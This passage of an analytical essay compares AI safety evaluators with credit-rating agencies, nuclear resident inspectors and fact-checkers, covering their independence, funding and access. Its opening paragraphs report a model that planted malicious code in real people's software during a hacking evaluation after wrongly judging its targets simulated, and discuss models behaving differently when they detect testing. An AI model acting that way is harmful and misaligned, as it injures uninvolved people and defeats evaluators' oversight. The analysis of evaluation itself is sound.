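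A model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI hacking evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

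Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators need to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objected that sampling real use doesn't let anyone anticipate problems. Such sampling would also make evaluators more dependent on AI companies, which hold the usage records.

If a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently, an evaluator could be independent and careful and still be wrong. Fact-checkers lost trust mainly in arguments about fairness, but AI evaluators could lose it in one day if a model they had called safe did serious harm.

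### Governments and small numbers

Unlike fact-checkers, AI evaluators have government institutes doing the same work, some of them larger than the evaluators' own organizations. Brundage and colleagues put UK AISI at more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Governments in California and Europe are also writing outside evaluation into their rules. These institutes and rules make evaluation less likely to shrink as fact-checking did if one company loses interest, though a government institute could take over work that nonprofits do now.

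Even a government institute can't count on access. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to UK AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organizations and that the company was working with the US government to expand access. The US government had banned exports of an earlier version that summer, so export policy is a likely explanation. UK AISI did test OpenAI's new model the same week.

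There are also far fewer AI evaluators, with perhaps a few dozen organizations evaluating frontier AI compared with hundreds of fact-checking projects. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the dedicated safety evaluators, including the government institutes, probably had only a few hundred people working full time on safety evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members, all in the United States or Britain.

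AI evaluators should have more bargaining power than fact-checkers had, because there are so few of them. Meta could lose Snopes and still have plenty of partners, but an AI company has few respected evaluators to choose from, and the companies that signed the White House accord will all be looking for auditors at once. Transluce's terms with OpenAI suggest that evaluators have not used this power much so far. A small field is also more vulnerable to scandal. PolitiFact's embarrassment over Alan Grayson did little harm to fact-checkers in Kenya, but if METR were caught hiding a finding, most people would not know of another evaluator to trust.

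The shortage will be hard to fix quickly. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the team that built the model, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. Starting a fact-checking site didn't require that kind of expertise.

### Two closer comparisons

Credit-rating agencies and nuclear inspectors both judge the organizations that give them access, as AI evaluators do.

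| | What they judge | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers in Meta's program | Users' posts | Meta | Meta |
| Credit-rating agencies | Bonds and similar debts | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | A power plant | The government, largely from fees on the industry | The government |
| METR | AI models and companies' safety practices | Mostly donors | Usually the AI company, for unreleased models |

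### Credit-rating agencies

A company or government that borrows by issuing bonds usually pays an agency such as Moody's or Standard & Poor's to rate how likely it is to repay. Bonds with the top rating, AAA, have historically had an expected loss rate below 0.05 percent, according to a 2010 statement published by the Senate Homeland Security Committee.

Investors paid for bond ratings until Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. The average increase was about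 a fifth of a rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest.

A higher rating may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. The paper's explanation is that a contract with the issuer should help the agency get private information. Cooperation can also help AI evaluators get private information, as when OpenAI gave METR's investigators more transcripts than it had first selected.

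Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies badly inflated the ratings of some complex investments. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds whose income goes to investors in layers, with the safest layer paid first. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) studied one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. The agency used its own statistical model to calculate how much of each pool qualified for a AAA rating. On average, it rated an extra 12.1 percent of the pool AAA beyond that amount.

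The adjustments were largest for the CDOs that the model rated least favorably. In the bottom fifth, the model supported a AAA rating for 42.6 percent of the pool, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4 percent. For a $1 billion CDO, that difference is $268 million more debt with the safest rating. Analysts may adjust a model's result for good reasons, but CDOs with larger adjustments did worse afterward. Griffin and Tang estimated that if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards, the AAA layers would have averaged BBB, near the bottom of what investors consider safe.

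The banks that designed CDOs could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for it. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee and try another agency. AI evaluators keep their tests private partly to prevent companies from preparing for them as the banks did with the rating software.

Using more than one agency did not solve the problem. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that Moody's and S&P often made quite different assumptions about a CDO, yet typically gave AAA ratings to exactly the same share of it. AAA layers rated by both agencies were more likely to default than those rated by only one. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to embed several evaluators, but this may add little protection if the evaluators compete for invitations from the same company.

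The inflated ratings had causes besides payment by issuers. The Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also blamed inaccurate models, too few staff, and rules that barred some institutions from buying investments without good ratings. Coffee (2008) told the Senate that such rules turned ratings into "regulatory licenses." Issuers would keep buying ratings even if everyone knew they were inflated, because many investors could not buy a bond without one.

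No law has ever required companies to use fact-checkers, so Meta could stop paying them. If lawmakers require AI companies to get an evaluator's approval, evaluators will have steady customers even if their work is poor. Credit rating agencies downgraded mortgage investments in large numbers in July 2007, and Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Senate staff considered the downgrades the immediate trigger of the financial crisis. S&P and Moody's later settled with the American government over inflated ratings, but *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) still describes them as the two major agencies. They kept their customers after their ratings failed, while many fact-checkers lost theirs without any evidence that their verdicts had worsened.

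The comparison with rating agencies is weakest on money, because METR and Transluce do not depend on fees from the companies they assess. This could change if companies hire commercial auditors to fulfill the White House accord. Rating agencies also judge thousands of bonds, so investors can count how many default. Evaluators have no comparable record of outcomes for catastrophic risk. Inflated evaluations could therefore last longer than inflated ratings did, even if evaluators have less reason to inflate their results.

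### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that licenses reactors, has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. Its rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. If the inspectors find a serious problem, the commission can fine the owner or order it to shut down the reactor.

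This is close to what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have promised evaluators, except that a plant owner can't revoke the inspectors' access. The resident inspectors show that people can work inside a company every day without depending on its goodwill, and that a company can help fund its inspectors without controlling them. Plant owners pay fees that cover most of the commission's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors or refuse to pay.

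Legal authority over a company helps less if the company employs the people who use it. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 percent of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

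Government regulators don't need a company's invitation to inspect it, but they can still miss problems or give too much weight to the company's finances. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors had missed the damage. The commission had also let the plant keep running for several weeks after the date by which its staff wanted the plant inspected for cracks. Its inspector general later concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the owner had strongly influenced that decision.

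Nuclear inspectors also have an easier technical job. They can check a plant against written limits on pressure, temperature and leakage, and a reactor doesn't behave differently because an inspector is in the room. AI evaluators have no agreed limits for deception or loss of control. Even if Congress gave METR's staff the powers of nuclear inspectors, including the right to enter Anthropic's offices at any time, they would still have to work out whether the model had recognized that it was being tested.
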